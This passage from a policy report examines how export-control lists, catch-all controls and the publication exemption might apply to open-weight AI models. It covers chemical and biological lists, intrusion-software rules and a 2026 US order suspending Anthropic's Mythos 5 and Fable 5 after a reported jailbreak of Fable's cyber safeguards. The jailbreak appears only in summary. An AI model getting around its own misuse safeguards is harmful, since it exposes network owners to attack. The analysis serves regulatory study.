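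The group also tries to stop exporters from hiding listed goods inside unlisted ones. A machine that isn't on the list can still need a licence if a listed component is its principal element and a buyer could feasibly remove that component or use it for something else. Officials weigh the component's quantity and value, and the technical know-how involved.

### The "no undercut" policy

Under the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015), a government that wants to approve an export "essentially identical" to one another participant has refused must first consult that participant, unless the refusal has expired or the participant has withdrawn it. The government can still approve the export after the consultation, but it learns about the refusal and has a chance to hear the reasons before it decides.

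"Essentially identical" means the same chemical or biological agent, or equipment with the same or similar specifications, going to the same recipient. Both parts of this definition are hard to apply to open release. Published weights have no single recipient, so governments could compare only the models. Two developers' models are never the same in the way that two drums of a chemical are, so governments would need an agreed way to decide when two models are similar enough.

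The policy doesn't apply to refusals under catch-all controls. Participants are encouraged to share information about those refusals, but they don't have to consult before undercutting one. An advantage of naming an item on a shared list is that governments have a common description of what they have refused. Without one, they may not agree that two requests concern the same item.

### How the lists miss things

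Governments listed the precursors of Novichok nerve agents only after attackers had used one of the agents in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018. The Australia Group agreed to add precursors to its list in February 2020 (Australia Group, 2020). The US rule followed in June and added 24 chemicals that had previously been on neither the US list nor any multilateral one.

The 24 names left out another chemical that was also useful for making the newly listed precursors. The group later found this omission and agreed to add the chemical in 2023. The US did so in December 2024 through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Certain Australia Group Decisions* (2024), nearly five years after the group's original decision. When a list names individual chemicals, a chemist who understands the reactions can look for a related one that isn't listed. The group could instead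 define whole families of chemicals by their structure. That would close more gaps in advance, but it would also control chemicals that nobody has examined, some with ordinary uses.

Equipment entries can fail even when nobody is trying to get around them. The group's entry for centrifugal separators, which can separate cells from the liquid they grow in, described machines with polished steel or titanium parts that steam could sterilise in place. Drug manufacturers then began buying separators with parts they throw away instead of sterilising. These machines were comparable in function and potential for abuse but didn't fit the description, so the group had to add an entry for them in 2024. The same thing had happened with cultivation chambers, the vessels in which cells grow. The Bureau of Industry and Security found that disposable chambers had gained a significant share of the market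 and could do the job of a listed item, and the group brought rigid-walled ones under control in 2020.

In both cases, the entry described how machines worked at the time. Steam sterilisation was a good sign of a machine worth controlling until the industry found another way to keep equipment clean. AI developers change their methods much faster than separator makers do, so a release rule that defined dangerous models by their architecture or training method would probably go out of date within a few years.

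### Machines that make genes and peptides

The group has also extended its lists to tools that turn digital information into biological material. A nucleic acid synthesizer makes DNA or RNA from a sequence on a computer, so a user may not need a sample of the original organism. An earlier version of the Australia Group's list covered automated machines designed to make continuous strands longer than 1.5 kilobases (1,500 units of genetic code) with an error rate below 5%. The October 2025 list sets the limit at 0.5 kilobases and has no condition on errors. The group widened this control by lowering the limit, whereas governments kept raising the limit for computers. A limit based on a hazard can be lowered even when the machines have become common, because it depends on how much a machine helps with the dangerous task.

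In May 2021 the group agreed to add software for these machines to its list. BIS had already identified the software as an emerging technology that might need control and had proposed a US rule in November 2020. That rule took effect in October 2021. The control applies only to software that is designed for a listed synthesizer or assembler and is "capable of designing and building functional genetic elements from digital sequence data".

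Four respondents commented on the proposal, and BIS printed its replies in the Federal Register (2021). One objected to the words "capable of", arguing that software might be able to do something its makers never intended and its users never tried, and that an exporter might not know about it. BIS answered that a rule limited to software designed for making pathogens and toxins would have been "far too narrow", and that someone could have exploited what it left out.

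Both sides have a point, and the same disagreement would arise over AI. Hardly any developer designs a model to help with weapons, so a test based on design would catch almost nothing. But a general-purpose model can help to some degree with almost anything, so a test based on capability would catch too many models. The synthesis rule avoids the worst of this problem because its first condition covers only software for a small class of listed machines. BIS expected the rule to produce only 15 extra licence applications a year. An AI model that can design genetic sequences need not be software for any particular machine, so a rule for such models would need some other limit.

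Another respondent supported the control, warning that if the operating software for benchtop synthesizers is easy to get, someone could hack the devices to avoid any screening their makers build in to block dangerous sequences. Users can similarly strip the safeguards from an open-weight model.

The group turned next to peptide synthesizers, which make chains of amino acids. Longer chains form proteins, including many toxins. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, newer methods and instruments could make chains of more than 100 amino acids. Most of the protein toxins on the US list are longer than that, with an average of about 300. In 2024 the group agreed to control synthesizers that are at least partly automated and can make one millimole or more of peptide, counting everything the machine can produce in parallel in its largest vessels. A millimole is a fixed number of molecules,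 so the limit is on quantity.

BIS justified the control by the growing length of the chains, but the limit is on how much a machine can make. That choice is defensible, because quantity is easier to read from a specification and a weapons programme would need a useful amount of toxin. Still, a limit on quantity won't track the increases in length that prompted the control.

In September 2022, BIS first asked for public comments on controlling automated peptide synthesizers. Some companies replied that a control would damage US technological leadership and do little to stop the spread of biological weapons, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adopts New Chembio Controls, Finalizes Automated Peptide Synthesizers Rule* (2024). BIS went ahead, estimating that it would receive about 40 licence applications a year. The US control took effect in December 2024, and the EU added the machines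 to its list in November 2025, as the University of Liège reported. The process took more than three years from the first request for comments, even though officials already understood this class of machine and few companies export it.

### What the group has said about AI

The group has discussed AI at three annual plenary meetings in a row. The chair's statement from June 2024 mentions AI as a topic alongside DNA synthesis, automation and advances in synthetic chemistry (Australia Group, 2024). At the same meeting, participants updated their factors for listing items so the lists could adapt to new technology. In July 2025, participants discussed AI and "noted both its benefits and risks" (Australia Group, 2025). The June 2026 statement repeats the phrase (Australia Group, 2026).

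None of the three statements announces a control on AI models. The group may have made more progress in private, since it publishes little about its discussions. But its members would all have to agree on what a dangerous model is before they could list one.

The US took a different approach in January 2025 by controlling laboratory instruments that can produce training data. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Laboratory Instruments to Address Biotech Risks*, a law firm's summary, describes licence requirements for certain flow cytometers, which measure many features of individual cells, and for certain mass spectrometers designed for studying proteins. BIS was concerned that these instruments could quickly generate large biological datasets, which developers could use to train AI for military purposes, possibly including biological weapons. Instruments fit easily into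 the existing system because they have specifications and buyers. But the control doesn't restrict data that is already public, or trained models.

### Intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement's control on commercial spyware is the clearest example of how naming hazards in software can go wrong. By 2013, journalists and human rights groups had documented sales of such spyware to governments that used it against dissidents. That December, Wassenaar's members added the control to address this trade.

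They defined *intrusion software* by what it does. It must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protective measures. It must also extract or modify data, or change a program's normal path so that the program carries out instructions from outside. The definition excludes some common tools, including debuggers, which programmers use to find faults.

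The members controlled the systems and software for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not intrusion software itself. This was meant to cover companies that sell complete spying systems without treating every owner of an infected laptop as a malware exporter.

Security researchers objected that the definition described their own work. They often show that a flaw is real by writing an *exploit*, code that uses the flaw to make a program do something it shouldn't. Many exploits fit the definition because they defeat a protective measure and run outside instructions. Companies also hire testers to break into their networks before criminals do, and the testers use tools that generate and deliver exploits.

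The control on technology worried researchers even more. A researcher who finds a flaw in a foreign product has to explain to its maker how an attack would work, and that explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software. So could a conversation between colleagues of different nationalities in the same office, because US rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign person as an export. Waiting weeks for a licence would leave users exposed to attackers, who needed no permission.

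In May 2015, BIS proposed strict US rules to implement the control. Exporters would have needed a licence for every country except Canada, and BIS would normally have refused licences for items that supported *zero-day* exploits, which use flaws the product's maker doesn't yet know about. The proposal expressly covered commercial network-testing products. The publication exemption kept tools that anyone could download outside export control, so a firm that sold a testing tool to a known customer would have faced more restrictions than someone who posted a similar tool for everyone.

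BIS received nearly 300 comments, many about the proposal's effect on research and on responses to cyberattacks. It dropped the proposal, and the US returned to Wassenaar to renegotiate, with security specialists on its delegation.

In December 2017, the members agreed to use "command and control" in place of the broad words about operating and communicating with intrusion software. The new term is closer to what the operator of a spying system does. They also exempted certain software for delivering authorised updates. Most importantly, they excluded technology exchanged for *vulnerability disclosure*, which means reporting or analysing a flaw with the people responsible for fixing it, or for *cyber incident response*, which means sharing information about an attack with the people responsible for dealing with it.

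The US adopted the control in a rule issued in October 2021. The rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after Wassenaar's original decision, and created a licence exception for authorised cybersecurity exports. This exception lets companies send most of the controlled items to most countries without applying for a licence. It is much narrower for countries such as China and Russia, especially when the buyer is a government. Nobody may use it for an export that they know, or have reason to know, will help someone interfere with a computer system without the owner's permission.

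The revised control is much better than the first version, but its improvements depend heavily on who receives the item and why. Code that proves a flaw to a software company could also help an attacker break into its customers' networks, and nothing in the code distinguishes the two uses. The 2017 exclusions therefore apply to the act of reporting a flaw to the people who can fix it. A developer that publishes an AI model with strong hacking skills can't rely on an equivalent exclusion, because publishing gives the model to attackers as well as defenders.

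### Software for analysing satellite images

In January 2020, the US tried a far narrower description in one of its first export controls aimed specifically at AI software. The control covered software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, then the standard type of AI model for recognising images, to automate the analysis of geospatial imagery. Such imagery includes satellite photographs and three-dimensional scans of the ground. The same software can help armies find vehicles or missile sites and help city planners count houses.

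The software needed a licence only if it did four things: gave users a graphical interface for picking out examples of an object in the images, standardised those examples for scale, colour and rotation, trained the network on them, and used the trained network to find matching objects in other images. Exporters needed a licence for every destination except Canada. BIS put the software in a temporary category while the US sought agreement from other governments. Controls in that category lapse after a year unless BIS extends them, and it extended this one in January 2021.

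This description avoided the main fault of the intrusion software control. A developer could compare a product with the four features and get a fairly clear answer, and a general program for recognising images would not be covered. But, as with the steam-sterilised separators, officials had described the current way of doing the job, and the description is so specific that a company could escape it by changing something unimportant. A program that did the same work through typed commands instead of a graphical interface would fall outside it. So would one that trained a vision transformer, a type of network that many developers have since adopted for images and that need not use convolution.

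### Writing a better hazard description

These cases suggest that officials should describe a dangerous result without specifying the method of reaching it. For an AI model, the rule would name a task, such as helping a person without specialist training complete a step in making a weapon, where they could not complete that step without the model. A rule in this form would still apply to a new architecture or a renamed copy. However, officials would have to test models to apply it, and test results are uncertain.

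The description also needs a threshold for how much help is too much. The phrase "capable of" is tolerable for synthesis software because it applies only to programs for a few listed machines. Without a threshold, it would cover nearly all general-purpose models, since even a weak one can explain some basic chemistry. The threshold should measure what a model adds to the tools and information people already have, so that a model isn't penalised for repeating a textbook.

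Protecting defenders is harder, and how hard depends on the field. In biology, a developer may be able to leave out or weaken a few dangerous skills while keeping most of a model's medical value, much as the Australia Group exempts packaged medicines but controls the raw toxin. In cybersecurity, fixing a flaw and exploiting it both start with finding it. A rule that banned the release of any model able to find serious flaws would take a useful tool away from the people who repair software, many of them volunteers with small budgets. Regulators could set the threshold at a later step, such as carrying out a whole attack on a defended network without human help. That would allow the release of many useful models, because defenders need this ability less often. But professional testers do sometimes need it, and a skilled attacker could still benefit from a model that fell short of the threshold.

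Officials should also test the wording with defenders before agreeing to it internationally. Wassenaar's members adopted their definition of intrusion software in 2013, but the US received most of the objections to it in 2015, when changing a word required the consent of some 40 other governments. For the synthesis software, BIS published its proposal six months before the Australia Group's decision and had to answer only four respondents. The narrower subject explains much of the difference, but consulting before the decision also helped. With open models, officials could apply a draft description to models that are already public and see which ones security teams and laboratories would have lost.

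## What do end-use catch-all controls add, and can they reach published weights?

A control list covers only what its drafters foresaw. Catch-all controls cover unlisted items based on their end use or end user. They are the fastest tool in export control, and in June 2026 the US government used one to take two of the world's most capable AI models offline within hours. Both models were closed, however, and a catch-all is much harder to apply to weights that anyone can download.

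### Why lists need a backstop

Control lists are public, so weapons programmes can order items that fall just outside them. A buyer can avoid the Australia Group's 20-litre limit for fermenters, for example, by ordering several of 15 litres. Lists are also slow to change. Almost two years passed between the Salisbury attack and the decision to list Novichok precursors, and during that time officials had to rely on a catch-all to stop a sale of those chemicals to a suspected weapons maker.

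The US adopted its first broad catch-all, the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, in December 1990, after Iraq had built up its weapons programmes partly with ordinary Western equipment that no list covered. A catch-all also helps keep the lists short. Without one, officials would have a reason to list every pump, valve and computer that might someday help a weapons programme, which would burden every buyer.

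### How an unlisted item comes to need a licence

A catch-all needs an item within the government's jurisdiction, a prohibited end use or end user, and a trigger.

Catch-all controls can apply to ordinary items. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules that BIS administers, cover nearly everything made in or shipped from the US, including goods with no entry on the control list. But the US catch-alls can't reach anything outside the EAR, including most published information.

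The end use might be making a chemical weapon, and the end user might be the army of a country under an arms embargo. Some controls apply to named users. BIS's Entity List, for example, includes foreign companies and other parties that can't receive certain US items without a licence.

End-use catch-all controls apply based on what the exporter knows, suspects or hears from the government about the end use. Under the EAR, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it from signs that the exporter deliberately ignored the facts. Suspicion is a lower standard, and the EU lets each member state decide whether it is enough. If the government has told the exporter about the risk, nobody has to prove what the exporter knew.

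The table compares the main catch-all rules.

| Rule | Uses or users of concern | Destinations | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU regulation, Article 4 | Chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and missiles to deliver them | Anywhere outside the EU | Notice from the authorities, or the exporter's awareness |
| EU regulation, Article 4 | Military end use | Countries under an arms embargo | Notice or awareness |
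| EU regulation, Article 5 | Cyber-surveillance for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law | Anywhere outside the EU | Notice or awareness |
| Australia Group guidelines | Chemical or biological weapons | Any | Notice or awareness |
| Wassenaar understanding of 2003 | Military end use | Countries under a UN arms embargo, or a regional one that the exporting state observes | Notice or awareness |
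| EAR part 744 | Weapons of mass destruction, military and military-intelligence uses, some uses of advanced chips, named parties | Depends on the section | Notice or knowledge |

In the EU, the authorities decide whether to require a licence after an exporter reports a prohibited use. The Australia Group and Wassenaar rules work the same way. The US instead places the requirement directly on exporters, who break the law if they know of the use and ship without a licence.

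Wassenaar's members agreed on the narrowest of these rules in their *Statement of Understanding on Control of Non-Listed Dual-Use Items*. The rule covers only embargoed destinations, and each member can choose its own definition of military end use. It does not cover criminal groups or the armed forces of countries that are not under embargo.

The EU regulation also lets member states act on risks that the EU as a whole has not agreed on. Article 9 lets a member state control unlisted items through a national list for reasons of public security or human rights. The Netherlands used it in 2023 to require licences for some advanced chipmaking machines. Article 10 then lets other member states require a licence for an item on that list if they have told the exporter that the item may be intended for a use of concern.

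Article 4 would be a poor fit for an AI model with strong hacking skills unless the model's likely use were military and its destination were under an embargo. The public security ground in Article 9 would fit better, but each government would have to act separately.

### Letters to a single company

The US government usually gives notice in an "is informed" letter. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that BIS can use such a letter to impose a licence requirement immediately, without first publishing a draft rule and inviting comments. BIS is using these letters more often, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), and in 2025 it sent them to Nvidia about products for China.

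A typical letter requires a maker of chips or chipmaking equipment to get a licence before supplying particular customers who may be involved in weapons work, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The government doesn't publish the letters, but broader public restrictions often follow. Secrecy does limited harm when a letter concerns one exporter and a few customers, since hardly anyone else needs to know about it.

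### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic had held its Mythos model back from wide release because of its hacking ability. On 9 June 2026 it released Fable 5, a public version with safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable and approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). A US company, reportedly Amazon, then warned officials that it had found a way to "jailbreak" Fable, or get around its safeguards.

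On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before sending Mythos 5 or Fable 5 "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). "Foreign person" broadly means anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the US. The order therefore covered users in Paris, foreign students in Boston and some of Anthropic's own engineers. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violating it.

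Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal authorities Lutnick cited. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell an exporter that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The other, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

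The 2018 Act mentions informing a person of a licence requirement as one kind of interim control. But it refers to technologies identified through an interagency process, which Congress required to include a public comment period. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). His answer is easier to defend if the order rests on section 744.22(b), which deals with the risk in particular exports, than if it rests on the power over emerging technologies.

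Neither authority clearly supports a worldwide ban. Section 744.22 concerns the military-intelligence services of listed countries, but Lutnick used it to cover every foreign person, including citizens of close allies. Mayer Brown found that the models' reported hacking abilities gave a public factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but it found no precedent for such a broad requirement on those grounds. The practical argument for a broad ban is that a spy can open an account from an allied country under a false name. However, that argument applies to almost any online service, and if officials accept it generally, they no longer need to identify an end user.

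The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, a former White House AI official who described the government's position, called the source of the warning highly credible and said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable. By his account, Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the order was a last resort. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the jailbreak as essentially asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. According to the statement, this turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

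As in the dispute over intrusion software, many network defenders objected. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a public letter supporting Anthropic, so at least some defenders thought the order would hurt them more than it would hurt attackers.

On 26 June Lutnick partly lifted the order. Anthropic could now provide Mythos 5 without a licence to its own foreign employees, and to organisations listed in an annex to a new letter and their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The listed organisations were US operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. Lutnick kept the right to change the annex at any time, and Fable remained restricted.

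On 30 June the department withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick wrote that the department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to keep these commitments or if circumstances changed.

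### Is answering a prompt an export?

The order depended on treating access to a model as an export of that model. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might have been trying to control: the weights, certain dangerous outputs, and any use of the running model.

The weights are the easiest to fit into export law because they are the technology itself. But customers of a closed model never receive them, so a control on the weights alone would have mainly affected Anthropic's foreign employees, who might include some of the researchers needed to fix the jailbreak.

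For ordinary users inside the US, the government had to rely on the *deemed export* rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the US as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

The dispute is about what counts as a release. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access alone is not one, because neither reveals the underlying technology. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, treating an exchange with Fable as a release is "a considerable stretch". The user types a question and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights, architecture or source code.

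BIS's earlier advice about cloud computing also counts against the order. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website in June 2026. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. This suggests that members did not think BIS already had that power.

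The government could argue that access eventually gives a user something close to the model. In *distillation*, a developer asks a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another model. White House officials were worried about Chinese access and distillation, according to Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, and Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of distillation.

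Harvard Law Review compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Showing object code to a foreign person in the US is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code. If that slow and imperfect extraction doesn't turn object code into a release, it is hard to see why distillation should do so for a model's answers. The comparison isn't perfect, because distillation copies a model's abilities without recovering its weights. It therefore fits the legal idea of revealing a technology even less well, although it may be just as damaging to national security.

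A narrower theory concerns the model's outputs. The EAR define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use an item, so a model's detailed instructions for building a controlled item might be controlled technology. The user clearly receives those instructions, which avoids the problem of release. But Lutnick restricted the models as a whole, and according to Mayer Brown the letter identified no controlled item that the models were necessary for. To justify a complete ban on this theory, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which the two sides disagreed about.

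Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable and had employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act. It also argued that Fable and its outputs are informational materials, a category Congress has protected in sanctions law. Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 Act from the usual rules for challenging agencies in court, so an argument about the limits of the department's powers is one of the few that remain. The order was withdrawn a week later, so the court may never rule on the question.

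The government's main public defence was that foreign military intelligence might use the models. Officials also said they had first asked Anthropic to act voluntarily. Commerce did not answer Reuters' questions about its legal authority. The published arguments against treating access as an export seem stronger than those for it, at least until Congress changes the law.

Most of this dispute does not apply to open weights. Anyone who downloads the weights receives the model itself, so a foreign download is much closer to an ordinary export than a conversation with Fable is. A letter forbidding a developer to publish weights would therefore avoid the hardest question about the Anthropic order, but it would face the publication exemption and constitutional limits on restricting speech.

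### The price of speed

The order took effect within hours, while the control on peptide synthesizers took more than three years. No list could be updated that quickly in response to a jailbreak discovered after a model's release. Officials could also relax the order in stages as they learned more, which is hard to do with an entry on an international list.

The order came quickly but with little explanation. The letter gave no details of the security concern, and Anthropic says the government gave it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. Other developers could not tell which abilities would bring a similar order, or how well their safeguards would have to work to avoid one. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify recalling a model, no company could release a new frontier model, since all known safeguards have some weaknesses. If that is right, officials could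 enforce this standard only selectively.

They may have done that. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking skills, according to Rozenshtein. It was already in a separate dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, and Just Security noted speculation that officials had singled the company out. The public evidence doesn't establish that motive, but the government will have trouble disproving it while keeping its reasons secret. Members of Congress asked about the consequences for the wider industry in *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), from Representative Liccardo's office.

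The order also weakened the government's own system for reviewing models. Ten days earlier, the president had signed an executive order creating a voluntary process in which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. HSF Kramer questions how voluntary that process is, now that the government has shown it can act against a model afterwards. The threat may make developers cooperate more. But they may also conclude that passing a review is worth little, because the government had reviewed Fable before its release and this did not protect it.

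William Reinsch, a former US under secretary of commerce for export administration, writes in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict US controls encourage buyers to switch to foreign suppliers and other countries to develop substitutes, as happened with night vision equipment and communications satellites. He adds that loose controls let dangerous technology leak, and he sees no clearly right balance. A short emergency order probably does less to push buyers and countries toward alternatives than a permanent list entry, but foreign customers will remember that the US switched off a service they were using. Some European lawmakers took the episode as a reason to build up the EU's own AI industry.

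Officials could keep much of the speed with less secrecy. Mayer Brown suggests that once BIS knows which technical features concern it, it could publish a control in the temporary category of the US list, as it did for satellite-image software. Every developer could then read the same description. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) makes the related criticism that the US has neither a trusted, standard process for evaluating frontier models nor proportionate remedies for the problems it finds.

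A more basic weakness of using emergency letters to control open release is that they can't recall copies people have already downloaded. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights on 9 June, people around the world would have had copies by the time Lutnick wrote three days later, and his letter would have stopped only further distribution by Anthropic.

### Controlling chips by who uses them

Section 744.24 of the EAR, which BIS introduced in November 2026 for rented computing power, is also a catch-all. It applies when an exporter of advanced chips knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A company based elsewhere counts too if its ultimate parent is in one of these places.

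The threshold is a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). About 2,400 A100s would reach it. The H800s that DeepSeek used to train V3, each with a TPP of about 15,800, would have totalled about 32 million, well over the threshold. Operators can't avoid the threshold by dividing the work between linked data centres, because BIS adds their capacity together.

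The rule also applies when a chip's use changes after delivery. If a data centre in Europe bought chips for local customers and later rented a large share of them to a Chinese company, its operator would then need a licence, even though the chips had not moved. Data centres that were already serving such companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence or face restrictions on future exports. BIS reviews the applications case by case.

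Unlike the Anthropic order, this rule doesn't depend on treating remote access as an export. It regulates the shipment of a chip or a change in its use, and remote access matters because it is the end use. This gives BIS a more familiar legal basis. It also means exporters and data centre operators have customers whose ownership they can investigate.

The exemption for commercial recommender systems, which BIS did not consider the same threat to national security, spares much ordinary business but makes the rule harder to enforce, because the same chips can rank videos or train a language model. A data centre operator knows who is paying, but to find out what a customer is computing, it would have to inspect the work or rely on the customer's word. An exemption for harmless uses of an AI model would be even harder to enforce once the model was running on the user's own computer.

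The rule was part of a package that also formally rescinded the AI diffusion rule, including its entry for model weights. By the end of 2026, the US therefore had a detailed rule on who may use advanced chips but no control list entry for the models trained on them.

### Can a catch-all work without a known recipient?

Section 744.22 would apply if a US developer emailed the weights of a model with strong hacking skills to a foreign army's intelligence service. If the developer instead posted the weights for public download, officials would have no such recipient to point to. The National Security Policy Center's *Beyond Export Controls* notes that catch-alls could in theory cover software for training models when there is knowledge of military use, but that demonstrating such knowledge is "near impossible" for digital code and changes to model weights.

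The US definition of knowledge is also hard to apply to open releases. A developer may not know who will download a model but still be almost certain that someone in a hostile military will, if the model is good and free. Almost no open release would trigger a catch-all if the law required knowledge of a particular user, but almost every release of a capable model would trigger one if a high probability that some bad user exists were enough. Neither reading separates dangerous releases from harmless ones, as a catch-all is meant to do.

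Developers could be required to check who their users are, but a Just Security article on blanket bans on software exports warns that such checks would destroy "the core of open access". Limiting downloads to verified users would be a form of restricted release, similar to the annex of approved organisations for Mythos. This may be sensible for some models, but the restriction would last only as long as every approved user kept the weights secure, since one leak would make them public.

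Notice from the government is the only trigger that works without a known recipient. An official can name the model in a letter and require a licence for every destination, as Lutnick did. But the control then depends entirely on the item, so it is in effect a list with one entry, which perhaps only the developer may see. Officials would need good evidence about the model before publication. Such a letter could be useful for briefly delaying release while evaluators finish their tests. It would be a poor substitute for a public standard, because the developer could not know in advance which models would pass.

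Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work afterwards if they target the right "chokepoints". Because anyone can copy the file, he focuses on things around it that are still scarce or belong to someone a government can identify. Recent rules and proposals include several possible chokepoints.

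Computing power is the most developed of these, thanks to the November rule. A Chinese company that downloads an open-weight model may still need thousands of chips to train it further or serve it to millions of people. If it rents those chips abroad, the rule can apply. But a server with eight H800s has a TPP of about 126,000, roughly 1% of the threshold, and many open-weight models can run on one such server or on much less. A small group planning a cyberattack would not need enough computing power for anyone to notice. Chip controls can slow large state or commercial projects, but they offer little protection against harm a few people could cause with a single copy.

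Websites that host models are another possible point of control, because they are identifiable organisations that a government could order to remove a model or check who downloads it. A War on the Rocks article on liability for these hosts warns that the most sophisticated attackers would move to platforms beyond the reach of US regulators, and that each new requirement could push developers towards less regulated alternatives. Removing a model from the main websites would still reduce casual misuse, since many people won't search for a copy elsewhere, but it would also inconvenience the far larger number of users with ordinary purposes.

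A government can also pressure the publisher. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the Trump administration seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) found that no open-weight developer had been added over distillation by October. A listing would restrict what others can send the company, such as US chips and software, and could make its next model harder to train. It would not stop anyone from downloading models the company has already published, because the Entity List controls exports to a company, not what people receive from it.

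## Why is published information exempt, and when has the exemption been narrowed?

Export controls generally don't apply to information that is already public. A company may need a licence to email a controlled design to an engineer abroad, but not to send the same engineer a textbook. This *publication exemption* is the main obstacle in export law to controlling open-weight models. Governments can narrow it, and the US has done so for encryption software and for computer files used to make guns. Both exceptions apply to files that people post online for anyone to download.

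### What the rules exempt

The Wassenaar Arrangement puts its exemption in notes at the front of the dual-use list, so it applies to every category. The General Technology Note exempts technology "in the public domain", basic scientific research, and the minimum information necessary for a patent application. The General Software Note exempts software in the public domain. It also exempts software that shops sell to anyone from stock, if users can install it without much help from the supplier.

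The Wassenaar text's exemption for retail software does not cover encryption products, but its public domain exemption does. Free encryption software on a public website is therefore exempt, while a similar product sold in a shop may not be.

The EU list has the same notes for most categories, but its nuclear category is stricter. In the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), the nuclear technology note exempts information in the public domain, while the nuclear software note has no matching exemption. This is a precedent for treating published software more strictly than published knowledge in an especially dangerous field.

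The Australia Group's biological equipment list exempts technology and software in the public domain, and its definition of the term matches the EU's. Something is in the public domain if it "has been made available without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and copyright does not count as a restriction. The exemption does not cover materials, so a laboratory can publish the genetic sequence of a listed virus but needs a licence to ship the virus.

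The US rule is similar but more detailed. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software is "published" when the public can get it and is free to pass it on. Examples include subscriptions, public libraries, open conferences and public websites. The rule also covers manuscripts, datasets and algorithms that an author sends to journal reviewers, or to researchers conducting fundamental research, intending to make them public if the work is accepted.

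Published items fall outside the EAR altogether, so even an "is informed" letter can't reach them.

A developer that posts weights on a public website for anyone to copy and share fits this definition well. But many open-weight licences have conditions, such as a ban on military use, which restricts what people do with a model, not whom they give it to. A licence that forbade users to share the weights with people in certain countries would be closer to a restriction on dissemination, and might bring the model back under the EAR. The developer would then face more regulation for being more careful. A developer that gives its weights to a few foreign customers before a public launch is not publishing them, even if the launch is only a week away.

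### Why governments exempt published information

Published information is exempt partly because control is futile after publication. In 1979 the US government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. Six months later a newspaper printed similar details, and the government dropped the case. This reason is at least as strong for model weights, because a copy works as well as the original. But it justifies an exemption only for information that is already public, so it gives no reason to allow the first release.

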